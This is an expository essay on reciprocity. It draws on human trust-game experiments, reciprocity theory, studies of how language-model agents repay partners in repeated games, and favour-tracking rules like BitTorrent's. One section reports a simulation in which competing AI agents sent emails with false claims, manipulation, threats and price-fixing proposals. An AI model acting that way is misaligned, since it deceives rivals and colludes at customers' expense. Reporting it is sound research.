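Asking the firm what to do is least practical when B is leaving this afternoon. The firm would gain nothing further by repaying B, so A can't justify an hour of help as an investment. The firm may still owe B gratitude and is free to spend its time on that, but A can't make that choice for it without permission. If A has no instructions and can't reach anyone in time, the duty of loyalty requires it to turn B away, even though the firm might have been glad to help.

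## Why people repay: what experiments show

People disagree about three aspects of past favours: whether agents repay them when they have nothing to gain, whether counting them helps or harms the agents that do it, and who bears the burden of repayment. Economists have run many experiments on the first question. They can pair strangers only once, hide everyone's identity and announce which round is the last. This comes close to a last encounter, which is hard to find in ordinary life.

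### The trust game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the best-known game of this kind in 1995. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) describes its rules. Every participant starts with $10. A sender may pass any part of her $10 to an anonymous receiver in another room, and the experimenters triple whatever she sends. The receiver then decides how much of the tripled amount to send back. Even the experimenters cannot tell which participant made which choice.

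Sending a dollar is a favour like B's hour, since the sender gives up $1 and the receiver gets $3. Returning a dollar only moves it from one person to the other. If both care only about money, they fail to cooperate for the same reason as Hume's farmers and end up with $20 between them when they could have had $40.

In the original experiment, senders passed on $5.16 on average and receivers returned $4.66, so senders lost a little by trusting. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov, 2006) notes that many later experiments had the same result. Senders don't seem to be acting carelessly, since people sent no less when Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000) presented the game differently and prompted participants to think strategically.

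The $4.66 may reflect generosity or a dislike of inequality rather than repayment. A sender who passes on all $10 has nothing left, while the receiver has $40. A receiver with either motive might give the sender some of that money even if it had come from a lottery. The trust game can't separate these motives from repayment because it has no equivalent of agent D, who never did A a favour.

### Separating repayment from generosity

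Cox supplied the missing comparison with students at the University of Arizona in 2000. In one group, 32 pairs played the trust game. In another 32 pairs, Cox gave the receivers the same sums that receivers in the first group had got, and gave their partners what the first group's senders had left, without anyone in these pairs sending money. These receivers knew how much their partners had, but not that other people's choices had determined the amounts. They could hand over money to their partners just as in the trust game.

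Receivers returned an average of $4.94 in the trust game and gave $2.06 when nobody had done them a favour. Generosity or a dislike of inequality can account for about 42% of what receivers returned, which leaves $2.88 for reciprocity. The gap was wide for large sums. Five of the 13 receivers whose senders had trusted them with everything returned at least $10, compared with one of the 13 who had the same $30 without a favour. Four of the 13 trusted receivers still kept all the money.

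The amounts varied so much from person to person that the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. If the favour made no difference, a gap in the averages at least this large, in the direction Cox expected, would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The equivalent figure is 6% on a test that compares the ranking of the amounts, and 22% on one that compares their whole distribution. Researchers usually require a figure below 5%.

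Cox also ran a version with 30 pairs in which receivers could not return any money. Senders still gave an average of $3.63, compared with $5.97 in the trust game. So most of the money sent in the trust game may have been a gift, and only the rest sent in the hope of getting something back.

In *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment online with participants in the United States. Senders again gave less when receivers could return nothing. But receivers who got their money automatically did not send back significantly less than those whose partners had chosen to send it. The entry *How to identify trust and reciprocity* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other attempt to repeat the study.

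The failure to replicate makes the $2.88 hard to rely on, though it doesn't prove that the favour had no effect. The result may also depend on the analysis. Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, extended the same design and found reciprocity once they accounted for how unequal the sender's choice had left the two people.

In a simpler game, the receiver could either share or leave the sender with nothing. EconPort's *Students / Subjects*, a teaching page on experimental economics, reports that of the 17 receivers whose senders trusted them, only 4 shared.

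### When people know the last round has come

The trust game compares how people behave after a favour with how they behave without one. Another approach is to test whether people return a favour when there will be no future interaction. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, had 180 people at Tilburg University play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round one player chose first, and there was a 60% chance that another round would follow.

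In the main version, with 30 pairs, the players chose before they knew whether the round was the last, so each made one choice in case it was and another in case it wasn't. The second player also made separate choices for a first player who cooperated and for one who refused. This let Reuben and Suetens compare how the same person would respond to the same favour when another round would follow and when none would. The table shows the second players' choices.

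| Second player's choice | More rounds to come | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate only if the first player does | 39% | 16% |
| Cooperate either way | 9% | 5% |
| Cooperate only if the first player refuses | 3% | 1% |
| Refuse either way | 49% | 78% |

Second players returned cooperation 48% of the time when more rounds would follow and 21% of the time in the last round, so about 44% of the repayment remained. Some of that was generosity, because 5% of second players would have cooperated whatever the first player did. Without them, the rates were 39% and 16%, so about two fifths remained.

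The second players' most common way of cooperating was to repay while more rounds remained and refuse in the last one. This made up 33% of their strategies. Only 6% consistently answered cooperation with cooperation and refusal with refusal, whether or not the game would continue.

In the last round, returning cooperation took 11 points from the second player and gave the first player only 12. A has a better reason to help than these players had, because one hour of A's time would save B three. The experiment also compared partners who had cooperated with partners who had refused, whereas D is a stranger. Some of the 16% may therefore have been withholding help from refusers more than repaying those who cooperated.

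A few people who repay sincerely can give everyone else a reason to repay. Reuben and Suetens calculate that a selfish second player should build a reputation for cooperating if more than 2.8% of first players would reward it even in the last round. First players did respond to past conduct when more rounds remained, cooperating 79% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 28% of the time after a refusal.

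### Favours of varying cost

In *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011) studied favours whose cost varied from period to period. Each period, a computer proposed payoffs for two players, such as a loss of 20 for one and a gain of 60 for the other. Either player could veto the proposal, which left both with nothing. The proposals never reduced the pair's total, so a player who accepted a loss was doing the other a favour.

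In an experiment by Cabral and colleagues, 132 students at New York University each played ten games. Every game lasted at least six periods, and after that, each period had an 80% chance of being followed by another. The researchers calculated that two selfish players could keep up an arrangement in which each accepted any loss up to 27. Students who kept the same partner for all ten games accepted losses up to about 19 on average, and those who changed partners accepted losses up to about 10 to 13.

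One group of 28 students changed partners after every game and knew when a game had reached its last period. They accepted 19.4% of proposed losses before the last period and 11.2% in it, so they did favours 58% as often in the last period as before. Students who kept the same partner showed no such drop when they knew a game was ending (22.5% before the last period and 24.1% in it). Their partner could still return the favour in the next game.

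The remaining favours were not necessarily repayments. Cabral and colleagues scored each student's past kindness. Accepting a loss of 60, for example, added 0.6 to the score, and vetoing it subtracted 0.4. They then tested, separately for each student, whether a partner's higher score made that student more willing to accept a proposal. The effect was statistically significant at the 5% level for 5 of the 121 students they could test, and chance alone would produce about six such results.

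By contrast, 26 of the 132 students were more willing to accept a proposal when their partner stood to gain more from it. These students were being generous, and they might have been just as generous to D as to B.

Past kindness may have had a slower effect. Among students who kept the same partner, those whose partners had been kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five. In the published version, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014) still attribute most sacrifices to selfish, forward-looking reciprocity, but they also report "a more subtle way" in which past kindness matters. These students could have been repaying their partners, but they could equally have been responding to evidence, because a partner who has been kind for five games is more likely to be kind in the next five.

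Incentives may partly explain why people return favours even in a last round. Cabral and colleagues mention that people may bring habits into the laboratory from everyday life, where they usually meet the same people again.

### Kindness as part of what people want

If some people do repay with nothing to gain, a model of their choices has to include more than their own payoffs. In 1993 the economist Matthew Rabin proposed that people want to be kind to those they think are being kind to them, and unkind to those they think are being unkind. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, adapted his idea to games in which one player can see what another has done before choosing. With two agents, A's utility is

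A's payoff + Y × (A's kindness to B) × (B's kindness to A, as A sees it)

Y measures how much A cares about reciprocity and is zero or more. Kindness is the amount an agent intends to give the other, minus the average of the most and the least it could have given. In the donation game, B gets 3 if A helps and 0 if A refuses, so helping has a kindness of 1.5 and refusing has −1.5.

B's kindness depends on what B expected when it helped. If B thought A would never repay, B meant to leave A with 3 instead of 0, a kindness of 1.5. If B expected A to return help but refuse if B hadn't helped, B meant to leave A with 2 instead of 0, a kindness of 1. Repaying increases A's utility if Y is above 2/9 in the first case and above 1/3 in the second.

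The formula therefore fits Hume's remark that a benefactor's self-interest weakens the obligation. It applies even at a last encounter, because it doesn't depend on future help.

Isoni and Sugden (2018) explain in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory* why a confident expectation of repayment removes the kindness from helping in Rabin's original model. If B is sure that A will repay, B expects helping to leave both with 2 and refusing to leave both with 0. When Rabin works out what B could have given, he ignores options that are worse for everyone. That leaves helping as B's only option, so choosing it shows no kindness. A then has nothing to reciprocate and keeps its hour, so B's expectation of repayment turns out to be false.

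Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger avoid the paradox by counting refusal as a real option for B, because refusing would have left B better off if A had not repaid. Isoni and Sugden find this psychologically unconvincing. They suggest that people who repay trust are doing their part, as long as others do theirs, in a practice that benefits everyone involved. On that account, A can have a reason to return B's hour even if B was only being sensible.

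### Whether the giver's motive matters

Some of the evidence that intentions matter comes from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing. Cox reports that Sally Blount found in 1995 that people rejected fewer offers when they were selected by chance than when they were made by the person who would profit. When a third party with nothing at stake made the offers, the result depended on how Blount asked people for their decisions. This experiment is about returning unkindness, though. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger call the evidence on reciprocity mixed, and say the studies that support it do so especially for unkind acts.

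Isoni and Sugden cite a 2003 experiment by McCabe and colleagues as evidence that people repay kind acts. Participants were more likely to give up money for a partner who had trusted them than when they faced the same choice without any act of trust. The online replication of Cox's study counts against this finding.

Neither comparison shows whether A should expect people to treat a calculated favour differently from a kind one. *You always meet twice* comes closer. In that study, pairs played the trust game twice, but only some knew from the start that there would be a second game. Receivers who didn't expect one couldn't have returned money in order to get more, and senders rewarded them in the second game.

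But a selfish motive doesn't always prevent repayment, since Malmendier and Schmidt's buyers favoured producers whose gifts they knew to be attempts at influence.

*Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* (Dhaene and Bouckaert, 2010) tested the 2004 theory directly by also asking participants what they believed about each other. About 80% of the people who moved first did what was best for their own payoff, what the theory of reciprocity predicted, or both. This figure overstates the support for the theory because it includes people who were simply selfish. Nearly all the other first movers were kinder than the theory predicted. The people who moved second, as A does, mostly behaved as predicted.

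### From how people behave to how A should

Some people will give something up for a partner who helped them, even in a last round, but too few do so for B to profit by helping. If A repaid as often as the second players in Tilburg did in the last round, B would give up 1 by helping for an hour and could expect to get back 0.21 × 3 = 0.63.

Someone building an artificial A still has to choose a value for Y. It could be zero, the value that best fits the students in these experiments, or a much higher one. Knowing what people do would help A predict a human partner, but it doesn't show which value is right. In the last round, 78% of second players refused to cooperate and some of the others repaid, but neither fact would change Ross's belief in a duty of gratitude or Godwin's rejection of it.

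## How AI agents respond to a partner's past conduct

Someone who builds an agent on an existing language model can't freely choose how it responds to past favours. Training has already given the model some tendency to repay favours or to ignore them, and the builder has to find out which. Researchers usually study this by having models play repeated games. A model reads what its partner did in earlier rounds, then decides whether to cooperate, which means giving something up for the partner's benefit.

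### The reciprocity index

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on a set of games. Ten of these tested cooperation, such as a prisoner's dilemma or contributions to a shared pot. For these ten, Affonso calculated a reciprocity index by taking how often a model cooperates after its partner has cooperated and subtracting how often it cooperates after its partner has refused. Tit-for-tat scores 100 percentage points. An agent that ignores its partner's past conduct scores zero, whether it always cooperates or never does.

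| Model | Helps after partner helped | Helps after partner refused | Reciprocity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | 32.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 behaved much like a tit-for-tat agent. GPT-4o Mini overlooked refusals about four times as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did. GPT-5 Nano refused nearly everyone, so a partner gained almost nothing by helping it. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly more likely to help partners that had just refused.

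These figures are for specific model versions, most of which have since been replaced, and a successor can behave quite differently. Among OpenAI's small models, overall cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. The rows also aren't fully comparable, because Affonso tested nine of the larger models, including Opus 4.6, only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, while the other sixteen also played one another.

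### Reaction or habit

A high index doesn't prove that a model is reacting to its partner. Over many ten-round games against tit-for-tat, an agent that picks its first move at random and then repeats it would have an index of 90, higher than that of Opus 4.6, even though it ignores its partner's moves. When it starts by helping, both help throughout. When it starts by refusing, its partner helps once and then refuses. The agent therefore helps on 90% of the occasions after its partner helped and never after its partner refused.

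Opus 4.6 can't have been simply repeating its own previous move, because it helped in the first round of every game and later refused some partners. For models whose first moves vary, we need to separate the effect of the partner's last move from the effect of the model's own last move.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, estimated how often five models help after each of the four possible outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma round. The models were Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Each played ten-round games against a copy of itself, 10,000 games in all. The percentages below are invented to show how the calculation works.

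| What happened last round | Who owes whom, counting that round only | Chance that A helps now |
|---|---|---|
| Both helped | Nobody | 90% |
| A helped, B refused | B owes A | 60% |
| A refused, B helped | A owes B | 40% |
| Both refused | Nobody | 10% |

On average, A helps 65% of the time after B has helped (the mean of 90 and 40) and 35% of the time after B has refused. Han and colleagues call this 30-point effect of B's conduct "reciprocity". A helps 75% of the time after A itself has helped and 25% of the time after it has refused, and they call this 50-point effect of A's own last move "persistence".

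A common shortcut is to compare only the two middle rows, in which the agents did different things, by subtracting the third from the second. A tit-for-tat agent would have 0% in the second row and 100% in the third, which gives −100. Our A gets +20, which wrongly suggests that it rewards refusals, when it is 30 points more likely to help after B has helped. Han and colleagues point out that this difference always equals persistence minus reciprocity (here 50 − 30), so a strong habit can hide an agent's reaction to its partner.

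Persistence was stronger than reciprocity in all five models, though only modestly in Claude Haiku 4.5. Four of the models were still more likely to help after their partner had helped, but Qwen was less likely to.

Because persistence exceeded reciprocity in all five models, the second row must be higher than the third. The models therefore helped more readily after a partner had just taken their help and given nothing than after they had just done the same to a partner. An agent that repaid what it owed would do the reverse, as a contrite agent does when it makes up for its own refusal.

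The experiment's design may have produced some of this persistence. Han and colleagues told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish, and these instructions had large effects, although Qwen and Grok helped more when told that they were selfish. If one agent always helps because of its instructions and another always refuses because of its own, each agent's last move will predict its next one in the pooled results, even if neither agent tends to repeat its moves.

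Models also respond to the scale of the payoffs. Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves c/b unchanged, so a self-interested agent has no reason to behave differently. Yet Grok 4.20 cooperated 27% of the time at one scale and 91% at another. A builder who tests a model with favours worth 3 points can't assume it will return favours worth 300 in the same way.

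Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, use a measure that avoids the problem of habit. They look only at rounds in which the model helped, and compare how often it helps next when its partner also helped with how often it does so when its partner refused. In the table above, the difference is 90% minus 60%. They tested small models with freely downloadable weights and found two kinds of failure. Models trained mainly to follow instructions were often reluctant to stop helping partners that exploited them. Models trained to reason at length tended to pursue the immediate gain and so lost the partner's cooperation. A brief reminder to maximise the total payoff over all rounds made several of the reasoning models more reciprocal. This suggests that they were responding to incentive, since the reminder gave no new information about the partner and didn't change what the models owed.

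### When the model knows the last round has come

Affonso's prompts stated the number of rounds, so the players knew which round was the last. When people play such games, cooperation in the last round usually settles between 10% and 20%, but the models' rates varied far more widely.

| Model | Helps in round 9 | Helps in round 10, the last |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 58.9% |
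| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro returned help for nine rounds and then refused everybody. This was also the most common way of cooperating among the second players in Tilburg, and it is what we would expect from purely instrumental reciprocity. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning changed at the same point, from trust and reputation to defecting.

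Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. Neither explanation involves repayment. Its 56.9% rate of helping in the last round doesn't show repayment either, because that figure combines partners that had just helped with partners that had just refused. Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 helped 92.8% of the first group and 4.5% of the second. At those rates, it would have reached 56.9% in the last round if about 59% of its partners had helped in round nine. It would have reached the same total if it had stopped distinguishing between partners and helped 57% of each group. Affonso has published the choices round by round, so anyone could check which happened.

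Even a clear difference between the groups would leave some doubt about why a model helps. When both players have helped in round nine, neither owes the other, so a model that helps again in round ten isn't repaying a favour. It may be doing its part in a practice that has worked well, as Isoni and Sugden think people do when they repay trust.

### How much of the past a model can see

People forget, but a program can give a model a complete transcript of its dealings with a partner. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer transcripts help. Copies of the same model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance after each round that the game would continue. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

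Liu and colleagues found that in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined when the models were shown more past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92.1% with two past rounds to 20.6% with 80. In a trust game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rose from 0.1% with one past round to 51.2% with two, then fell to 9.5% with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more however many rounds the models were shown.

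The theory of Glynatsi and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that a longer memory allows milder reactions to each refusal. But an old refusal stayed in the declining models' records for dozens of rounds, along with the retaliation it had provoked, and the models seem to have kept finding reasons there to refuse.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the record mattered, and not just its length, by keeping the transcript at 80 rounds but replacing the oldest 78 with invented ones in which everybody had cooperated. Cooperation in the trust game recovered substantially in all five models they tried. The models' present decisions therefore depended on conduct far back in the record. But debt doesn't easily explain the recovery, because both sides cooperated in the invented rounds, so neither would have much to repay. The invented rounds more likely served as evidence that the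 partner was cooperative, or as a pattern for the model to continue.

Liu and colleagues also paired two copies of the same model, one that could see two rounds of past play and one that could see 80. Both copies had played the same game, but in the trust game the Llama 4 Scout copy with the shorter memory cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner.

Models often cooperated less when asked to write out their reasoning. In one game with 80 past rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time when it gave only its decision, but 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. The written reasoning often listed the partner's past refusals, which may have made another refusal easier to justify. As the records grew longer, the models used fewer words about trust and continued cooperation, but not noticeably more words of suspicion.

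A builder could give the model a summary instead of the transcript. Liu and colleagues propose this for future research, along with selective forgetting. One such summary, a running balance of favours, would reduce 80 rounds to a single number, in which one refusal by each side would cancel out.

### Favours done to somebody else

When partners keep changing, a model can judge a new partner only by how that partner treated others. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this situation with repeated games between the same players. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1. The chance of another round was 0.8, above the threshold of 0.5 for those payoffs.

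With fixed partners, the models achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperation. With changing partners and a record of each partner's last three rounds, they achieved 32%. The figure dropped to 23% when the record also showed whom the partner had dealt with and how those agents had behaved, even though the leading eight norms depend on such information.

The models refused 80% to 100% of the time against agents that had just refused. They also cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. This second difference may not be a response to past conduct, because agents lacked a history only in the first round, and cooperation may have declined in later rounds for other reasons.

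Tewolde and colleagues had another model classify the reasons the players gave. Reciprocity was occasionally cited when partners were fixed, mostly by Gemini and Claude, but never when partners changed. The players' most common reasons for cooperating were their own payoff and what strategic play required.

Zhu and colleagues had more success getting agents to cooperate with changing partners by letting them gossip. In their donation game, six of the eight models never helped anybody without gossip. When recipients could post public messages about how donors had treated them, the models helped 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The donors cannot have been repaying a benefactor, because no agent met the same partner twice. The messages gave donors evidence about the recipient and a reputation to protect.

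When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with just a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents were told which number meant approval. Even then, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages.

When the agents knew how long the game would last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, with or without gossip, but some of the ordinary chat models kept helping.

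### Helping without an earlier favour

Some models help when they have received nothing and can expect nothing. In the donation game without gossip, GPT-4o Mini helped strangers 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%, although both had instructions to pursue their own interest. In Tewolde and colleagues' single-round baseline, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, while the newer models almost always refused.

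This generosity makes returned favours harder to identify. Researchers would have to measure it separately and subtract it, as Cox did in the trust game.

First-round cooperation is weaker evidence of generosity. Claude Opus 4.6 always helped in the first round of Affonso's games, before its partner had done anything, but the games had a known length of ten rounds, so a self-interested agent might also have helped at first to get cooperation started.

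### Messages between competing businesses

Games with two choices leave out most of what happens between agents at work. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied agents with more freedom in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. In each of 20 simulations, several models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and emailing one another. The researchers classified 12.6% of the 2,583 emails as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices.

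After an agent had received a misaligned email, the odds that its reply would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high. If an agent would otherwise send such a reply 12% of the time, this increase in the odds would raise the probability to about 18%. Running low on stock had nearly the same effect, multiplying the odds by 1.58.

The analysis accounted for differences between models and between simulations, but it was observational, so something else may have influenced both emails. Also, some misaligned replies don't return harm for harm. If B proposes to fix prices and A agrees, both emails count as misaligned, although A and B are cooperating at their customers' expense. However, false claims were the most common type of misalignment, and answering one false claim with another fits retaliation or imitation better than cooperation.

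The study therefore provides some evidence about how models respond to bad conduct but none about how they respond to favours. Researchers could use the same simulation to study favours too, because its agents can give each other money or goods. For example, they could look at what happens after one agent sends spare stock to a rival that is about to run out.

### Training agents to reciprocate

Before language models, researchers tried to produce reciprocity through reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise its score. When agents learned the prisoner's dilemma independently in this way, they tended to end up refusing to cooperate with each other. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues changed the method so that each agent considered how its behaviour would affect what its partner learned. Pairs of these agents learned something close to tit-for-tat.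 A 2025 paper, *Learning robust social strategies with large language models*, applied a method derived from this one to language models.

Liu and colleagues took a simpler approach, giving Mistral-7B extra training on examples of reasoning about future rounds, all taken from a game about contributing to a shared pot. Its cooperation rose from 35% to 100% in the trust game with 80 visible rounds, which the training hadn't covered.

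It isn't clear that the model learned to reciprocate. Liu and colleagues selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not their final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate whatever happened. When two players help in every round, nobody can see how either would treat a partner that refused. If the retrained model would help such a partner too, past favours make no difference to it, and B could exploit it.

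### Separating prediction from debt

Most of these experiments measure how a model reacts to its partner's latest move, and the clearest reactions are to refusals. In a repeated game, as in ordinary life, a model can return help because past help predicts future cooperation, because returning it encourages more help, or because it treats the earlier help as a debt.

The instructions in some studies also make it hard to tell whether a model left to decide for itself would treat a favour as a debt. Tewolde and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points, Han and colleagues told theirs to minimise their own penalties, and Zhu and colleagues told theirs to pursue their own interest. A model that follows such an instruction can't repay a favour at a last encounter, so its refusal shows only that it is obedient and understands the game. Affonso's prompts come closer to a fair test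 because they contained only the rules, the history and a request for a choice.

In one setup used by Jung and colleagues, a model meets a stranger for a single round, sees the stranger's reputation and learns that its own choice will be anonymous and unrecorded. Its choice therefore can't be explained by hopes of future dealings with this partner or concern for its own reputation. But the stranger earned its good reputation by helping others, so the model owes it nothing. The experiments on loyalty and auditing also lack an earlier favour, although they do put pressure on models.

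Changing who received the favour would supply the missing comparison. Suppose a model is told that B once spent an hour checking the model's calculation, without being asked, and that B is now leaving and wants an hour in return. In a second version, B spent that hour on C's calculation. Everything else is identical, including B's full record with other agents, and the model is told that nobody will learn what it decides. In both versions, the hour is equally good evidence of B's character, and the model has nothing to gain from B. If the model helps B more often when it received the favour itself, it is treating the favour as a debt or an obligation.

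The same test could show what kind of debt the model is responding to. Researchers could vary whether the favour took B five minutes or a day, whether it succeeded, and whether B had hoped for something in return. A model that kept a balance of favours would respond to the time B spent and perhaps to whether the favour succeeded. Only a model with something like Hume's view of gratitude would help B less if told that B had hoped for something in return.

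## What each rule does to a whole population of agents

A test of this kind would show how one model treats a favour from one partner, but a rule followed by thousands of agents also affects those that have never dealt with B, such as newcomers with no record. Agents could ignore favours, count them only as evidence, keep a balance of favours with each partner, or pay for help with tokens that everyone accepts. These four rules differ in who gets help, how newcomers start, how much harm mistakes do, how cheats profit, and whether agents end up helping only members of a closed group.

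### Ignoring favours

If every agent helps whoever needs it, newcomers get the same help as old members, and nobody retaliates after a mistake. But an agent that never helps gets as much help as everyone else. If a favour gives the receiver b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the giver, an agent that receives and gives one favour a day gains 2 a day, while an agent that only receives gains 3.

The file-sharing network Gnutella relied on the generosity of a few users. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2016) cites studies finding that 1% of users met about half of all requests.

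They also calculate how many generous agents it takes before nobody else has a reason to help. In their example, each generous agent can meet 1% of requests, a met request is worth 1 to the agent that made it, and doing a job takes 0.1 from the helper. With 1,146 generous agents, the chance that none of them can meet a given request is below 1 in 100,000, so an agent that never works still gets almost every request met. If it makes one request a day and discounts the future by 0.01% a day, getting the remaining requests met forever would be worth less to it than the 0.1 it would lose by doing a single job.

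### Keeping a balance with each partner

Balances protect agents from partners that give nothing back, but only after the first few favours. Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, measured this in a larger version of his delivery simulation, with 100 agents that each had 500 packages. Some agents followed the balance rule, and the rest asked for help but never gave any. An agent working alone would have needed about 2,000 units of time.

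When the balance-keepers were cautious with strangers (β = 0.5), they finished sooner than the selfish agents unless about 80% or more of the group was selfish. At 90%, they did more work than if they had ignored everyone else. When they were readier to help strangers (β = 2), the selfish agents finished first in every mixture. Where only 10% were selfish, the balance-keepers also did better with β = 2 than with β = 0.5, because they formed more partnerships with one another, but the selfish agents gained even more.

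A mistake about one favour changes only one balance, so it does little harm to the rest of the group.

The agents in these simulations never changed their rule. Sen and Dutta (2002), in *The evolution and stability of cooperative traits*, considered this a major shortcoming of such experiments, since rational agents would adopt whichever rule worked best. Sen's results suggest that if agents copied the more successful type, then with β = 0.5 a group that began with fewer than about 80% selfish agents would become balance-keepers, and one that began with more would become selfish. With β = 2, selfishness would spread from any of the mixtures he tried, until nobody helped anybody.

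Agents can also protect themselves by changing partners. In *Effects of parity, sympathy and reciprocity in increasing social welfare*, Sen, Crawford and colleagues (2020) placed agents in a network where, after 100 rounds, they could drop a partner and connect to someone their favourite partner recommended. Purely selfish agents did badly, and being able to change partners was essential for the group to thrive. But agents gave up unusually little to help in this prisoner's dilemma (0.1 to provide 5.1), so refusing saved them far less than a lost partner was worth. Relying on recommendations may also produce closed groups, because agents can't recommend newcomers they have never met.

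### Asking others about B

Agents can identify an exploiter sooner if they share their records. In another version of Sen's rule, A bases its decision on the sum of its own balance with B and the balances that all the other agents report having with B. A is then responding to more than a debt, because it owes B nothing for helping C. In a large group, the total mainly measures B's reputation.

When everyone reported honestly, sharing severely limited what selfish agents could gain, even with β = 2. Sen then let the selfish agents lie. Some lied individually, giving a bad report of anyone who had helped them. Once these liars made up more than about half the group, the balance-keepers stopped helping one another. Others colluded by also giving good reports of agents that had never helped them, most of which were selfish. The colluders overwhelmed the balance-keepers once they exceeded 20%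 of the group. The balance-keepers did about 75% more work than if they had worked alone.

Sen's solution was to have A believe only agents that had given it more help than they had taken. With this rule, in groups where half the agents were colluding liars, the balance-keepers needed 1,630 units of time and the liars 1,944. Compared with working alone, the balance-keepers saved nearly a fifth of their time and the liars about 3%.

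Cheats could still profit in large groups by taking a little from each agent before it learned to refuse. In a half-selfish group of 100, a cheat can get a first favour from at most 50 balance-keepers. In a group of 500, it can get one from up to 250, which would cover half of its 500 packages. In Sen's simulation, the liars finished ahead when there were 500 agents. They also did slightly better when each agent had only a few packages to deliver, because the balance-keepers needed time to learn whom to believe.

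The solution assumes that helpful agents are honest. Sen points out that an agent might give others a bad report about a helpful partner to discourage them from asking for that partner's help and keep more of it for itself.

### BitTorrent and its free uploads

BitTorrent lets people downloading the same file send each other pieces of it. Its creator explains in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) that earlier versions tracked how much each user had sent and received over the long term. This worked badly because the value of bandwidth changes quickly, so he replaced it with the average speed over the last 20 seconds. Each user's program uploads to a fixed number of others, normally four, choosing those currently sending it data fastest. It reviews the choice every ten seconds.

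In effect, Cohen replaced a balance of favours with a prediction of what a partner will send next, which the program bases on that partner's speed over the last 20 seconds. A partner that sent a lot this morning but has now stopped gets nothing for what it sent earlier.

A newcomer has no pieces to send, so under this rule it would never receive any. Each program therefore also uploads to one other user regardless of what it gets back, and switches to a different user every 30 seconds. Cohen compares this to helping in the first encounter of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. These uploads also benefit established users, who would otherwise have no way to discover faster partners.

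A weakness of the main rule is that a user must send data fast enough to be among a partner's best sources, but gains nothing from that partner by sending it faster. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues estimated in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* that a user could cut its upload to a partner from 100 to 15 kilobytes a second and reduce the chance of getting data back by only 1%. Cutting it further, to 10, would reduce the chance by about 40%.

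The program BitTyrant was built to take advantage of this. It looks for the lowest speed at which it can send data to each partner and still have the partner reciprocate. If a partner reciprocates for three rounds, BitTyrant sends it 10% less, and if the partner fails to reciprocate, BitTyrant sends it 20% more. It uses the bandwidth it saves to gain more partners. In 114 real groups of downloaders, it was typically 1.72 times as fast as a standard program.

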